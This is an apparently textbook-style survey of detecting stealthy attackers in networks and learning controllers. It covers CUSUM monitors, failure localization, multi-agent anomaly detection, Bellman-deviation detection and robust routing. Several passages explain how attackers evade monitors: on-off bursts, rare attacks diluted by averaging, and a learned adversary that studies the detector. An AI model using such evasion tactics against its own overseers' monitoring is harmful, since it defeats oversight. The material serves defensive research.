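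Page introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for factory quality control. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives an example in which the average of a measurement rises by a fifth of a standard deviation. A chart that uses each sample of five separately misses the rise, but a running total can detect it because small deviations in the same direction add up.

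To monitor a record of successes and failures, the monitor needs the ordinary failure rate and the higher rate it is meant to detect. After each outcome, it divides the outcome's probability at the higher rate by its probability at the ordinary rate, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero.

Suppose a route normally loses 2% of deliveries and the monitor is set to detect a rise to 10%. Each failure then adds ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61, to the monitor's score, and each success subtracts ln(0.98/0.90), or 0.085. In the run below, the alarm threshold is 5 and an attacker starts dropping deliveries at the 41st.

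| Delivery | Outcome | Running total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | all succeed | 0 |
| 15 | fails by chance | 1.61 |
| 16–46 | all succeed | 0 |
| 47 | fails | 1.61 |
| 48–59 | all succeed | 0.59 |
| 60 | fails | 2.20 |
| 61–65 | all succeed | 1.77 |
| 66 | fails | 3.38 |
| 67–77 | all succeed | 2.44 |
| 78 | fails | 4.05 |
| 79–80 | both succeed | 3.88 |
| 81 | fails | 5.49, alarm |

The chance failure at delivery 15 has no lasting effect, because 19 successes cancel it. The later failures arrive too close together for the successes between them to cancel them. Detecting the attack takes 41 deliveries in this run, compared with an average of about 60. An honest route would set off a false alarm once in several thousand deliveries.

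CUSUM does not let its total fall below zero, so a node cannot build up credit. A relay with 100,000 good deliveries is no better protected than one that has just joined. CUSUM does not remove the problem of forgetting, however, because an on-off attacker can still wait for the total to fall between bursts.

To find the relay in the two-route example, the monitor must look for a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 2.1%. A failure now adds only 0.049 and a success subtracts 0.001. With the threshold at about 3.4, standard approximations give one false alarm per million deliveries and an average delay of about 97,000 deliveries, in which the relay attacks about 97 times. This is less than half the 212,000 deliveries the single count needed, though the two tests measure false alarms differently. Reducing false alarms to one per ten million deliveries raises the average delay to about 182,000.

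As with the single count, most alarms will be false if few relays are compromised. The operator can still use them by counting how often each relay triggers one. With the lower threshold, an honest relay averages one alarm per million deliveries and a compromised one averages about ten.

CUSUM works best when the attack is the size it was tuned for. The version tuned for a rise to 10% would hardly ever detect the 0.1% attacker, because on that relay the successes still outweigh the failures and the total keeps returning to zero. An operator can run several totals at once, each tuned for a different size, but every added total brings more false alarms.

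The test is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed failure rate of honest routes. If an honest route fails 2.05% of the time but the monitor is set for 2%, the average time between false alarms drops from a million deliveries to about 230,000. An error of that size is hard to avoid, because an estimate from 78,000 attack-free deliveries is still typically off by 0.05 percentage points.

When the monitor inspects every delivery, the operator also has to decide how many deliveries to group into each update. *Sample size and the Binomial CUSUM Control Chart* (2001) examines this choice. In the run above, a monitor that updated once per 100 deliveries could not have raised an alarm before delivery 100. Even then it might have missed the attack, because the successes before delivery 41 would have offset the later failures.

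### Probes that look like real traffic

All of this assumes that the monitor sees what happens to real deliveries. Often it sends test messages instead, and a compromised router can forward those while dropping everything else. Avramopoulos and Rexford, in *Stealth Probing*, go through the obvious alternatives and find a way around each:

- A router can forward ping messages, the standard way to test whether a destination responds, and drop the data.
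- It can give traceroute packets the same special treatment.
- If the destination sends back a count of the packets it received, the router can forge the count.
- If the two ends share a key and authenticate the counts, forgery fails, but the counts do not reveal delays or attacks on particular addresses.

Their solution is to send the data and the probes through the same encrypted tunnel between two routers, one at each end of the path. The sender pads the probes to match common packet sizes and sends them at irregular intervals. Alternatively, some of the data packets can serve as probes. The sender applies a function to each packet before encrypting it, the receiver applies the same function after decrypting it, and the receiver must acknowledge any packet with a low enough result. Routers in between handle only encrypted packets and cannot distinguish the probes, so they cannot drop data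 without sometimes dropping probes. These routers do not need new software.

This makes the measured loss rate unbiased, but the monitor still needs just as many observations. If one packet in 100 is a probe, collecting 212,000 probe results takes about 21 million packets.

The tunnel may help more by reducing the damage per attack. Encryption hides the original sender's and receiver's addresses and the packet's role in a TCP connection, so a router can no longer pick out one victim's SYN packets. If only one delivery in 100 is worth attacking in the two-route example and the relay can't tell which, its average damage per attack falls from 1,000 to about 10. Packet sizes and timing may still help the attacker guess which packets to target.

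### Locating the faulty link

Once the monitor detects that a path is losing packets, the operator can compare it with other paths. Avramopoulos and Rexford call their version of this comparison Byzantine tomography, where "Byzantine" describes components that may behave in any way, including sending false reports. The method searches for the smallest set of routers that includes at least one from every faulty path.

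Suppose three paths are faulty. One runs through routers 1, 2 and 3, another through 4, 2 and 5, and the last through 6, 2 and 7. A compromised router 2 would account for all three faults, so the method identifies router 2 as the culprit. This could be wrong, because routers 1, 4 and 6 might all be compromised, but that would take three attackers instead of one. A compromised router can also file false reports. If routers sign their reports, it can only accuse paths that it is on, so any path it accuses does contain a compromised router.

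An attacker can make the search harder by dropping packets on only one path. All three routers on that path then remain suspects. Avramopoulos and Rexford reply that such an attacker also does less damage, and that the operator can restart all the suspects or send traffic around them. This answer is reasonable if the paths are equally important, but weaker if one matters much more than the others, such as a path that serves a hospital.

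The method also depends on accurate labels. If the monitor wrongly marks a path that avoids router 2 as faulty, the smallest explanation will also include an uncompromised router. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 100 honest paths, the monitor will wrongly mark about five paths in each round of testing.

A controller may not need to find the compromised node. Avramopoulos and Rexford suggest trying another route for paths that cross several companies' networks. If the sender's network has three providers and the receiver's has two, there are six provider combinations to choose from.

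To locate a fault on a single path, the sender needs reports from the nodes along it. Barak, Goldberg and Xiao (2009), in *Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet*, gave the first formal definitions of security for this task. They explain why the sender can identify only a faulty link, not a faulty node. Suppose router 2 ignores everything that router 1 sends. Router 1 could produce the same evidence by discarding all traffic to and from router 2 and claiming that router 2 is silent. The sender cannot tell these cases apart, so it can only narrow the fault to the link between them. If the operator removes that link, one honest node may lose a connection.

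The definitions also do not ask the sender to distinguish malice from congestion.

The simplest of their protocols works packet by packet. The receiver acknowledges each packet, and every node keeps a record of what passed through it. If an acknowledgement does not arrive, the sender requests reports from the nodes. The last node writes a report and authenticates it with a key it shares with the sender. Each earlier node adds its own report, authenticates the whole bundle and passes it back towards the sender. If a compromised node removes or alters a report from further along the path, it creates an inconsistency at its own position. The sender attributes the fault to the link where the inconsistency nearest to itself appears. Each router has to store information about every packet in transit, so Barak and colleagues consider this protocol highly impractical for ordinary Internet traffic.

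A method with less overhead is to sample packets and estimate the loss rate on each link. The natural design, in which each node separately acknowledges a sample, is insecure because a compromised node near the sender can tell which node sent an acknowledgement from how long it took to arrive. It can then drop only the acknowledgements from one innocent node, which makes that node look faulty. Encrypting the acknowledgements does not help, because the attacker relies on their timing. Barak and colleagues solve this by having every acknowledgement start at the receiver and look the same.

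They prove that their sampling protocol works if it observes a number of packets of the order of

K² ln(K/δ) / (s g²)

where K is the number of intermediate nodes, δ is the allowed probability of error, s is the fraction of packets sampled, and g is the gap between the loss rate that should not raise an alarm and the one that must. As in the sample-size formula, halving the gap quadruples the number of packets. Longer paths are also expensive. Going from 4 nodes to 20 multiplies the number by 25, before the logarithm adds a little more. With 4 nodes, a gap of 0.1 percentage points, a 5% chance of error and every packet sampled, the expression comes to about 70 million, up to a constant factor. (This is a number that suffices, and a better analysis might allow a smaller one.)

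The proof also requires the gap to be much larger than K times the rate at which congestion drops messages on each link, and this condition matters more for rare attacks. If a path with four intermediate nodes loses 2% of its packets to congestion, spread evenly over five links, each link loses 0.4%, and four times that is 1.6%. The relay in the two-route example adds only 0.1%, so the guarantee does not cover it, however many packets the sender observes.

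Barak and colleagues also prove that in any secure protocol for this task, every intermediate node must share secret information, such as a key, with the ends of the path. For protocols that check every packet and add few messages, they give evidence that every node must use its key in cryptographic computations, so a simple checksum is not enough. They conclude that such protocols may suit small, highly secure networks but are probably impractical across the Internet, where competing companies own the nodes and a core router has about two nanoseconds per packet. An operator who owns every node, as in a factory or a power grid, does not have the problem of competing owners.

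### Predicting what other agents will do

When several learned agents work together, each can watch the others. Kazari, Shereen and Dán proposed a detector for this setting in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that needs no model of the environment or of the attack.

The team first learns its task, and its policies are then frozen. Each agent trains a recurrent neural network, a kind of network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to predict every teammate's next action from what the agent itself observes. A team of ten needs 90 such predictors. At each step, the agent compares the probability it gave to the teammate's actual action with the probability of the action it thought most likely:

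ln [ P(action taken) / P(most likely action) ]

The normality score is the average of this quantity over a window of recent steps, and the agent raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. If the most likely action had a probability of 60%, the quantity is 0 when a teammate takes that action, −0.69 when it takes one with a probability of 30%, and −4.09 when it takes one with a probability of 1%. Because of the division by the largest probability, a teammate does not lose points merely because its situation is hard to predict.

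Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in a game of tag, a task in which five agents collect food on a grid, and two battles from the video game StarCraft II. One attack took over an agent's actions to minimise the team's reward. Another falsified the agent's observations. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the detector rates an attacked episode as more abnormal than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

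| | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents | Tag | Food collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on actions | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Attack on observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

In the larger StarCraft battle, where an episode lasts up to 150 steps, the detector caught these attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

They then trained an adversary that knew the detector. Its reward combined the harm to the team with the normality score, and a weight on the score controlled how cautious it was. In three of the four tasks, more cautious adversaries were harder to detect but also did less harm. But in the food-collection task, one adversary did as much harm as the original attack on actions and was detected in only about 20% of episodes.

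Kazari and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents see too little of each other's situation to judge whether an action is normal, or because the task requires such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins it. The result means that a high AUC against existing attacks is weak evidence that the monitor would detect an attacker that has studied it. They also show that solving a relaxed version of the adversary's problem would give an upper limit on the harm from any attack that stays undetected on average. In practice, reinforcement learning has to find that solution, and if it finds a poor one, the apparent limit is too low.

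All of these attacks continued once they had begun. An adversary that acts on one step in 1,000 would not act in about 86% of 150-step episodes. In the rest it would usually act once, and even an action with a predicted probability of 1% would lower the episode's average by only about 0.03. A shorter window dilutes the action less, but the score then varies more by chance, so the threshold has to be lower to avoid false alarms. In the StarCraft tests, short windows made detection slower.

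### Bellman deviation detection

A single controller has no teammates to monitor, but its Q-values are predictions. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) uses Q-values to detect an attacker that sits between the controller and the system it runs. The attacker steers the real system towards disaster while sending the controller false readings that look normal. It generates these readings from its own estimate of how the system behaves, which it built earlier by eavesdropping.

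The Bellman equation, after which the method is named, states that a correct Q-value equals the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the Q-values are correct and the readings are genuine, the temporal-difference errors for each state and action therefore average out to zero. The detector works as follows:

1. Train the controller without interference and find an upper bound, ε, on the error of any Q-value.
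2. During operation, record the temporal-difference error at every step, separately for each combination of state and action.
3. Average the errors for each combination, leaving out combinations that have occurred too rarely for the average to settle.
4. Raise an alarm if the largest average, ignoring its sign, exceeds (1 + γ)ε.

The threshold follows from two learning errors that can shift an average. The Q-value of the current state and action may be wrong by up to ε, and so may the value of the next state, though the discount factor γ reduces that second error to γε. With enough data, an honest system's average shifts by at most (1 + γ)ε.

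An attack shifts the average further because the attacker's estimate of the system is imperfect. Suppose an action really leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6, and otherwise to one worth 5, counting the reward for the step. If the attacker's false readings use a probability of 0.5, the average drops by 0.1 × (10 − 5), or 0.5. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest such shift over all states and actions the minimum value drift, Φ. Learning errors may hide up to (1 + γ)ε of it, and what remains still has to exceed the threshold. This gives the condition for guaranteed detection without false alarms:

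Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

The controller must therefore know the system better than the attacker does. An attacker that eavesdrops longer makes smaller mistakes, so the drift shrinks. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the controller's training time must grow in proportion to the attacker's, and that no detector can improve on this proportionality. The required time also depends on the discount factor γ, through (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. Raising γ from 0.4, the value in their simulations, to 0.9 multiplies this expression by about 400.

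The simulations use a small task with 11 positions in a row, where the controller tries to stay near the middle and its moves sometimes overshoot or fall short. The controller trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker for one. After this training, the largest average rose above the threshold during an attack and stayed below it without one. Over 1,000 trials for each combination of training times, the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as the theory predicts.

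Rani and Franceschetti also extend the theory to attackers that switch on and off, and say that it still detects them reliably. In their analysis, an attacker that is active for a fraction ν of the time produces only ν times the drift, so the condition becomes

νΦ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Averaging therefore dilutes a rare attack. With γ = 0.4 and a drift of 0.5, the controller can detect a constant attack if its Q-values are accurate to about 0.18. If the attacker is active on one step in 1,000, the Q-values have to be accurate to about 0.00018. Learning errors typically shrink with the square root of the amount of training, so this thousandfold gain in accuracy would take about a million times as much training. The claim of reliable detection holds only for controllers that meet the stricter condition. The simulations did not include an intermittent attacker.

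The modified condition also assumes the attacks are spread evenly over states and actions. If the attacker concentrates them on a state-action combination that makes up 1% of all steps, the drift there is 100 times as large. But if that combination hardly ever occurs, the detector may leave it out because its average has not settled. An attacker that sends true readings in all but one situation has a minimum value drift of zero, so the guarantee no longer applies, although the detector might still catch it.

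The same averaging also applies to the two-route example, where the relay changes the sender's costs but not its readings. After clean training, Q(A) is −5. Once the relay starts attacking, the average cost rises to 6 and the average temporal-difference error settles at −1. There is no next state to value, so the threshold is ε, and the sender is sure to detect the relay eventually if its estimate of route A's normal cost is accurate to within 0.5. However, the sender needs the average only if honest losses of 1,000 also occur from time to time. If honest losses are never that large, a single attack is enough to reveal the relay, because each attack produces an error of −1,000.

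In either case, the sender must be trained while the relay is not attacking. If the relay was already attacking during training, Q(A) settles near −6, the errors average zero, and the detector treats the attacks as part of the route's normal performance.

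## Learning from outcomes which nodes to avoid

If the relay on route A was already attacking while the sender trained, the sender has no attack-free record to compare its outcomes with. It can still learn which route performs worse. It does not need to model any node or decide which one is compromised, because it only has to choose well between routes.

### How plain Q-learning responds to a rare attack

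If the sender uses route A 500 times, the chance that it sees no attack is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In that case its estimate stays at Q(A) = −5, as it would if the relay were honest, because the update rule changes an estimate only when a reward differs from what the sender expected.

An attack raises the sender's estimate too much, and the effect then fades. In the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.1, one attack raised the estimated penalty for using route A from 5 to 105. Each use without an attack then removes a tenth of the excess, so after 34 such uses less than 3 is left and A's estimate is below B's again. If the sender explores by picking a route at random on 10% of deliveries, it uses A on only 5% of them during this period, so the 34 uses take about 680 deliveries. The sender then returns to A, where the next attack comes after 1,000 uses on average.

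Over a long period, this sender uses route A for roughly 60% of its deliveries, and its average cost is about 6.8 per delivery, compared with 6 if it always used A. Even with the detours to B, it still suffers about six attacks in every 10,000 deliveries.

A smaller learning rate prevents the overreaction. At a rate of 0.001, one attack raises the estimated cost by about 1, and the estimate stays near the true average of 6. But the sender then needs thousands of deliveries to notice any change, including an ordinary rise in the price of a route. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) reaches a related conclusion about security spending. It shows that a defender who only responds to past attacks can compete with one who plans ahead, provided that the defender learns from the whole history and doesn't overreact to the latest attack.

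However, a sender with accurate estimates will keep using the compromised route, because its average loss is still lower. If the sender can't tolerate a loss of 1,000, better learning won't help, and it has to minimise something other than the average loss.

### Average cost and tail risk

Tail risk, often called CVaR (conditional value at risk), is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For a fraction f, it equals

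CVaR = the minimum over c of { c + average of max(cost − c, 0) / f }

On route A, the minimum is at c = 5 for any fraction above 0.1%. The average excess over 5 is 0.001 × 1,000, or 1, so the tail risk is 5 + 1/f. The worst 1% of deliveries therefore cost 105 on average. One in ten of these deliveries is attacked and costs 1,005, and the rest cost the usual 5. Every delivery on route B costs 8, so its tail risk is 8 at any fraction. A sender that minimises tail risk will choose B for any fraction below a third.

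The answer also depends on how many deliveries the sender adds together in a batch before it picks out the worst cases. The table shows the cost per delivery in the worst 1% of batches for different batch sizes.

| Deliveries in each batch | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 | 8 |

A sender that could be ruined by one loss should use the first row. A company that settles its accounts after a million deliveries should use the last row and stay on A, because even an unlucky million deliveries would cost less there. The instruction "minimise the worst 1%" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether that means the worst 1% of single deliveries or of totals over many deliveries.

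Changing the objective does not give a sender experience of attacks. If it has used A 500 times without an attack, it will estimate the tail risk at 5, the same as the average. Even after an attack, the estimate is very noisy. The worst 1% of 1,000 deliveries is ten deliveries, so the estimated tail risk is 5 if the record contains no attack, 105 if it contains one and 205 if it contains two. The chance that it contains none is 37%. Tail-risk learning discards most of the data by design, so it needs more rare events than learning an average does.

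Another way to change the objective is to alter the reward. Hajar, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2023), in *RRP*, point out that the lowest-cost path through a network may contain malicious nodes, which a Q-learner is not trained to avoid if it only minimises cost. In their protocol for medical sensors, the reward for using a neighbour is −(1 − T), where T is the neighbour's trust score. The penalties add up along a path, so the learner prefers paths that are both short and trustworthy.

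This works if the trust score changes. But with the Beta scores calculated earlier, the penalty would be 0.021 for the compromised relay and 0.020 for an honest one. Two honest relays would incur a total of 0.040 (ignoring the discount factor), so the learner would choose a route through the one compromised relay over a route through two honest ones.

### Making rare events common in training

If the engineer has a simulator, the sender does not have to wait for attacks to occur at their natural rate. The standard technique is importance sampling, which simulates the rare event far more often than it really happens, then reduces its weight in the calculation to compensate.

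Suppose the simulated relay attacks 10% of deliveries instead of 0.1%. Each simulated attack then gets a weight of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, and each clean delivery gets a weight of 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. A run of 1,000 deliveries contains about 100 attacks instead of one. If the attack's true average damage is 1 per delivery, the estimate from this run is typically off by about 0.1. At the natural attack rate, it would typically be off by 1, which is as large as the true average damage.

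The same weights can also scale the Q-learning update. An attack still produces a temporal-difference error of about −1,000, but a weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1 scale it down, so Q(A) falls by only about 1. Training can therefore include many attacks without any single one changing Q(A) too much.

Importance sampling needs an attack in the simulator and a figure for how often it really occurs. It makes learning about a known danger cheaper, and it is no help with an attack that nobody has thought of. If the engineer doesn't know the rate, the weights contain a guess. (Training with an assumed attack probability, covered in the next section, makes that guess explicit.)

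### Choosing routes by their end-to-end results

The problem is harder in routing, where there are thousands of possible routes and attackers cooperate. *Routing amid Colluding Attackers*, by Eriksson, Faloutsos and Krishnamurthy, presents Sprout, a protocol for wireless networks in which devices relay each other's traffic. Sprout judges whole routes by whether packets arrive, without trying to identify which node caused a loss.

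Sprout first generates routes at random. Starting from the sender, it picks each next hop with equal probability from the neighbours it has not yet considered, until it reaches the destination or a dead end. Colluding attackers can announce fake links that look like shortcuts, and a protocol that looks for the shortest path will tend to choose them. Sprout ignores speed and distance at this stage, so it does not favour these links.

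Next, Sprout scores each route it has tried. The destination returns a signed acknowledgement for every packet, which nodes along the way cannot forge. The score is

score = (delivery ratio / round-trip time)² / (1 + late packets × outstanding packets)

where outstanding packets are those not yet acknowledged and late ones are those overdue. Sprout divides its traffic between known routes in proportion to their scores. It also keeps trying new routes, often at first and less often once it has several, but never below a fixed minimum rate.

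Keeping scores for routes instead of nodes also stops attackers from framing an honest node by making it look faulty, because nobody keeps a record of that node. The protocol in *ODSBR*, by Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues, instead tracks down faulty links. Eriksson and colleagues object that colluding attackers can invent large numbers of links, and the protocol has to find each one to be bad before it succeeds. In *Dynamics of learning algorithms for the On-Demand Secure Byzantine Routing protocol*, Awerbuch, Cole and colleagues later studied ways to speed up ODSBR's learning, including a reputation weight for nodes as well as links.

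Random routes are long, which makes them more likely to include an attacker. In a network of 200 nodes with about eight neighbours each, Eriksson and colleagues calculate an average of 13.7 hops. With one attacker in the network, 6.6% of the generated routes would include it, and with 16 attackers, 68% would include at least one. But Sprout needs to find a good route only once, because its scoring then sends most of the traffic along that route. In simulations with 64 attackers among 200 honest nodes, about one attempt in ten found a good route, and 95% of sender–destination pairs had one within 40 attempts.

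Sprout also ran on 31 devices on one floor of a university building. When one device began dropping every packet, the delivery rate dipped slightly and Sprout moved the traffic elsewhere. In another test, three attackers announced 40 fake links and dropped all the data they received. Shortest-path routing delivered nothing, while Sprout was barely affected. Without any attack, Sprout's throughput was within 15% of shortest-path routing's.

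The test closest to a stealth attack used a "gray hole", a device that forwards some packets and drops the rest. Sprout avoided it at every forwarding ratio tried, from 10% to 90%. But even at 90%, the gray hole dropped one packet in ten, which is 100 times the attack rate of the relay on route A.

Sprout's scoring formula shows what would happen if an attacker dropped a smaller share of packets. If two routes are equally fast and an attacker on one of them forwards a fraction m of its packets, the compromised route receives m²/(1 + m²) of the traffic. This leaves out the penalty for late packets, as Eriksson and colleagues do in their analysis. The attacker drops the most packets by forwarding about 60% of those it receives, which destroys about 11% of everything the sender transmits. Sprout hardly reacts to an attacker that forwards 99.9%, whose route still receives 49.95% of the traffic,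 compared with 50% if it dropped nothing.

A single dropped packet also has no lasting effect on a route's score. The testbed version gave each new result a weight of about a tenth, so one loss cuts a perfect route's score by about 19%, and about 20 successes restore it almost completely.

Sprout halves the relay's opportunities in this case because it uses two routes. Eriksson and colleagues rely on this effect against what they call the Jellyfish attack, in which a node drops only a few packets that matter to higher-level protocols. They acknowledge that such an attack may be too small for routing-level security to detect, and argue that spreading packets over several randomly chosen routes mitigates it. That seems right, but their experiments did not include this attack. When a sender already has a safe route, spreading packets also exposes them to relays that the sender could have avoided.

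Awerbuch, Holmer and Rubens proposed reinforcement learning for routing against Byzantine nodes in a 2003 technical report. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the method assumes an accurate map of the network's links, which colluding attackers can falsify. In *Provably competitive adaptive routing* (2005), Awerbuch, Holmer and colleagues present a protocol that aims to keep throughput competitive even if the adversary adapts to the protocol's choices. They prove how quickly it converges and report preliminary simulations. "Competitive" means compared with a benchmark, which in this kind of work is usually the best choice available in hindsight.

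### What a regret bound promises

Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by making the best single choice every time. If xᵢ(t) is the reward that route i would have given at step t, and i(t) is the route the learner actually used, then over T steps

regret = max over i of Σ xᵢ(t) − Σ x_{i(t)}(t)

Avramopoulos, Rexford and Schapire, in *From Optimization to Regret Minimization and Back Again*, apply this idea to Internet routing. Each sender treats its available paths as the options in a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. The sender doesn't need reports from intermediate routers, which a compromised router could falsify.

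They use an algorithm called Exp3, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With K paths, it works as follows:

1. Give every path a weight of 1.
2. Choose path i with probability pᵢ = (1 − λ) wᵢ / Σw + λ/K, where λ is the share of choices made purely at random.
3. Observe the reward x of the chosen path.
4. Multiply that path's weight by exp(λx / (K pᵢ)), leave the others unchanged and return to step 2.

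Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the learner sampling some paths less often than others. A path used 1% of the time gets a hundred times as much credit per success as one used all the time.

With a suitable λ, the expected regret is at most about 2.63 √(TK ln K). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the regret per step approaches zero. The bound holds even if an adversary sets the rewards after watching the learner's earlier choices. Avramopoulos and colleagues conclude that as long as one path is free of adversaries, the sender can match that path's performance, whatever happens on the others.

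They also tested what happens when many such learners share a network, since each one's traffic slows the others down. In a simulation of Internet2, a network for American research institutions, 72 flows ran Exp3 at once. Average queueing delay was almost optimal after 100,000 steps, which would take under ten minutes at 5 milliseconds per step. These simulations included no attackers, so the evidence that Exp3 protects against them comes from the theorem.

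For the two-route sender, the theorem offers much less than it seems to. Costs range from 5 to 1,005, so a reward of 1 has to represent a saving of 1,000. In the original units, the bound on regret per delivery is about 3,100/√T. It falls below 2, the difference in average cost between the routes, only after about 2.4 million deliveries. On route A, the relay would attack about 2,400 times in that period. The required number of deliveries rises with the square of the largest possible loss, so guarantees of this kind are weakest exactly where losses are rare and large. (Exp3 may do better in practice than its worst-case bound.)

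More data would not help the sender avoid rare, large losses either. Route A is the best single choice on average, so a sender that uses A for a million deliveries and loses 1,000 on each of a thousand of them has zero regret. Low regret does not limit the size of any single loss, and the theorem would still hold if all the attacks happened on the same day.

The hindsight comparison can also mislead when the attacker reacts. Suppose the relay attacks only after it has carried ten deliveries in a row. A sender that keeps alternating between the routes will see a perfect record on A and calculate that using A every time would have cost 5 per delivery, but doing so would have set off the attacks. In *Optimal control for networks with unobservable malicious nodes*, Liu and Modiano (2021) make this point about their own benchmark, which compares policies on a fixed sequence of events even though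 a different policy might have produced a completely different sequence.

### When only some of the feedback is corrupt

Exp3 allows for an adversary that controls every reward. Other bandit algorithms assume that each option has a fixed average reward and that an adversary can alter only some of the rewards. The total alteration, usually written C, is the largest change made to any option's reward at each step, summed over all steps. The best of these algorithms don't need the value of C in advance, and their regret is roughly what it would be without an adversary, plus an amount proportional to C.

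This is useful if the attacker falsifies reports. Suppose the attacker forges a few failure notices for route B to drive traffic onto a route it controls. B still performs as well as before, and an algorithm that tolerates some corruption will keep using B. To mislead the sender for long, the attacker has to keep forging notices, which increases C.

This algorithm is the wrong tool for the relay on route A, because the relay's attacks cause real losses. If the attacks are treated as corruption, each one changes a reward from 1 to 0, so C is 1,000 after a million uses of A. The allowance for corruption is then about 1 per delivery in the original units (times a constant), which is the attacks' entire average damage. Because the uncorrupted cost of A is 5, the algorithm is designed to discount the attacks and stay on A. A sender worried about a single loss of 1,000 wants it to count the attacks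 and leave A. Before choosing such an algorithm, an engineer has to decide whether a strange result is a false measurement or a real event.

Bandits also ignore the state of the system, so, as Liu and Modiano note, they cannot represent queues, in which today's routing decision affects tomorrow's congestion. Their algorithm, MWUM, keeps queues under control in a network where some nodes are hidden from the controller and work against it. MWUM instructs only the accessible nodes and relies on occasional estimates of the hidden queues. They prove that the total backlog grows less than linearly with time, provided some policy could have achieved this against the same sequence of events.

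The estimates may be wrong, but their errors must also grow more slowly than time. If the errors grow in proportion to time, there are networks that no controller of this kind can stabilise.

Keeping queues stable is a different goal from avoiding rare losses, though. A relay that drops one packet in 1,000 doesn't lengthen any queue and may shorten one. The guarantee can also hold while service is poor for long stretches. In one of Liu and Modiano's examples, a node can send two packets per step and normally receives one. An attacker adds two more per step for the first half of the period and then stops. The backlog climbs to about half as many packets as there are steps in the period before it drains. The sequence still meets their condition, which depends only on the final backlog.

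### Routing with a model of how nodes behave

All these learners start with no information about any node. The alternative is to specify how honest and compromised nodes behave and let the sender infer which kind it faces. Irissappane and colleagues do this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller cannot observe the state directly. The controller keeps a probability for each possible state, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation and bases its actions on them.

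In Irissappane and colleagues' system, the hidden state includes whether each neighbour is fit to carry packets. A sensor initially assigns a 50% probability to a neighbour being fit. With the rewards given earlier (150 points for a fit neighbour, −200 for an unfit one), it should use the neighbour only if that probability is above 57%. At 50%, it does better to request an evaluation, which reduces its reward by 10 points and is right 87% of the time. A favourable result raises the probability to 87%, which makes the expected gain from using the neighbour about 105 points. An unfavourable result lowers the probability to 13%, and the sensor looks for another neighbour.

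A single partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for the whole task was too large to solve, so the task was split into three POMDPs. One chooses the next hop, another decides when to raise or believe an alarm, and the third evaluates a neighbour by asking other nodes about it. The policies were computed in advance because computing them on a running sensor would use too much of its battery.

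In simulations with 100 sensors, 20 of which dropped every packet, the system delivered 97% of packets after 100 time steps. An earlier learning method that never consulted other nodes delivered 73%. When 60% of the nodes gave false ratings to promote one another, the system still delivered 96%, or 93% without the alarm component. On a physical network of ten sensors, it delivered 91.5% under the same kind of attack.

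These results depend on probabilities that the researchers mostly chose by hand. For example, the model assumes that a truthful neighbour gives the right answer 90% of the time and that a colluding one lies 70% of the time. The researchers tested one such assumption, that random raters lie 50% of the time, by simulating raters that lied 40% or 60% of the time, and performance held up. This suggests that the method can tolerate modest errors in a probability, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform against kinds of attacker that the model leaves out.

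The relay on route A is one of those, because the model treats every node as either forwarding or dropping. Each time a truthful neighbour reports that the relay forwards, the odds that it is a forwarding node rise ninefold, and each report of dropping divides them by nine. After 999 good reports and one bad one, the sensor's estimated probability that the relay forwards is almost 1. An engineer could add a category for nodes that sabotage 0.1% of deliveries, but the sensor would then need the sample sizes calculated earlier to tell them from honest nodes.

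Even so, a model lets the sender act on an attack it has not yet seen, which none of the methods above allows. Suppose the sender thinks there is a 10% chance that route A has a relay like the one in the example. It can calculate that the worst 1% of deliveries on A will cost 15 on average, compared with 8 on B. If it cares about tail risk, it can choose B from the start. The sender has to get the 10% estimate from something other than its own record.

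### Tolerating a node that nobody identifies

Some systems can repair the damage without avoiding the malicious node. *Random Walk Learning and the Pac-Man Attack* takes this approach. It studies computations that move between nodes as random walks, where the malicious node, called Pac-Man, ends some of the walks that reach it.

Starting with more walks delays the loss of all of them but doesn't prevent it, however low the probability that Pac-Man ends a walk it receives. In a fully connected network of 100 nodes, a walk reaches Pac-Man about once every 100 steps. If Pac-Man ends every walk it receives, each walk lasts about 100 steps on average. If it ends one in 1,000, each lasts about 100,000 steps, and the last of ten such walks survives for about 290,000.

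*Random Walk Learning and the Pac-Man Attack* proposes a remedy called Average Crossing. Every honest node records when a walk last visited it. If the gap before the next visit exceeds a threshold, which suggests that walks have been lost, the node copies the arriving walk with some probability. Nodes don't need to communicate about this or identify a suspect node.

The method largely regulates itself. With ten walks in the 100-node network, a walk visits a given node about every ten steps, and the chance of a gap longer than 50 steps is about 0.6%. With only two walks left, that chance rises to about 36%, so copying becomes much more frequent when the walks are close to dying out.

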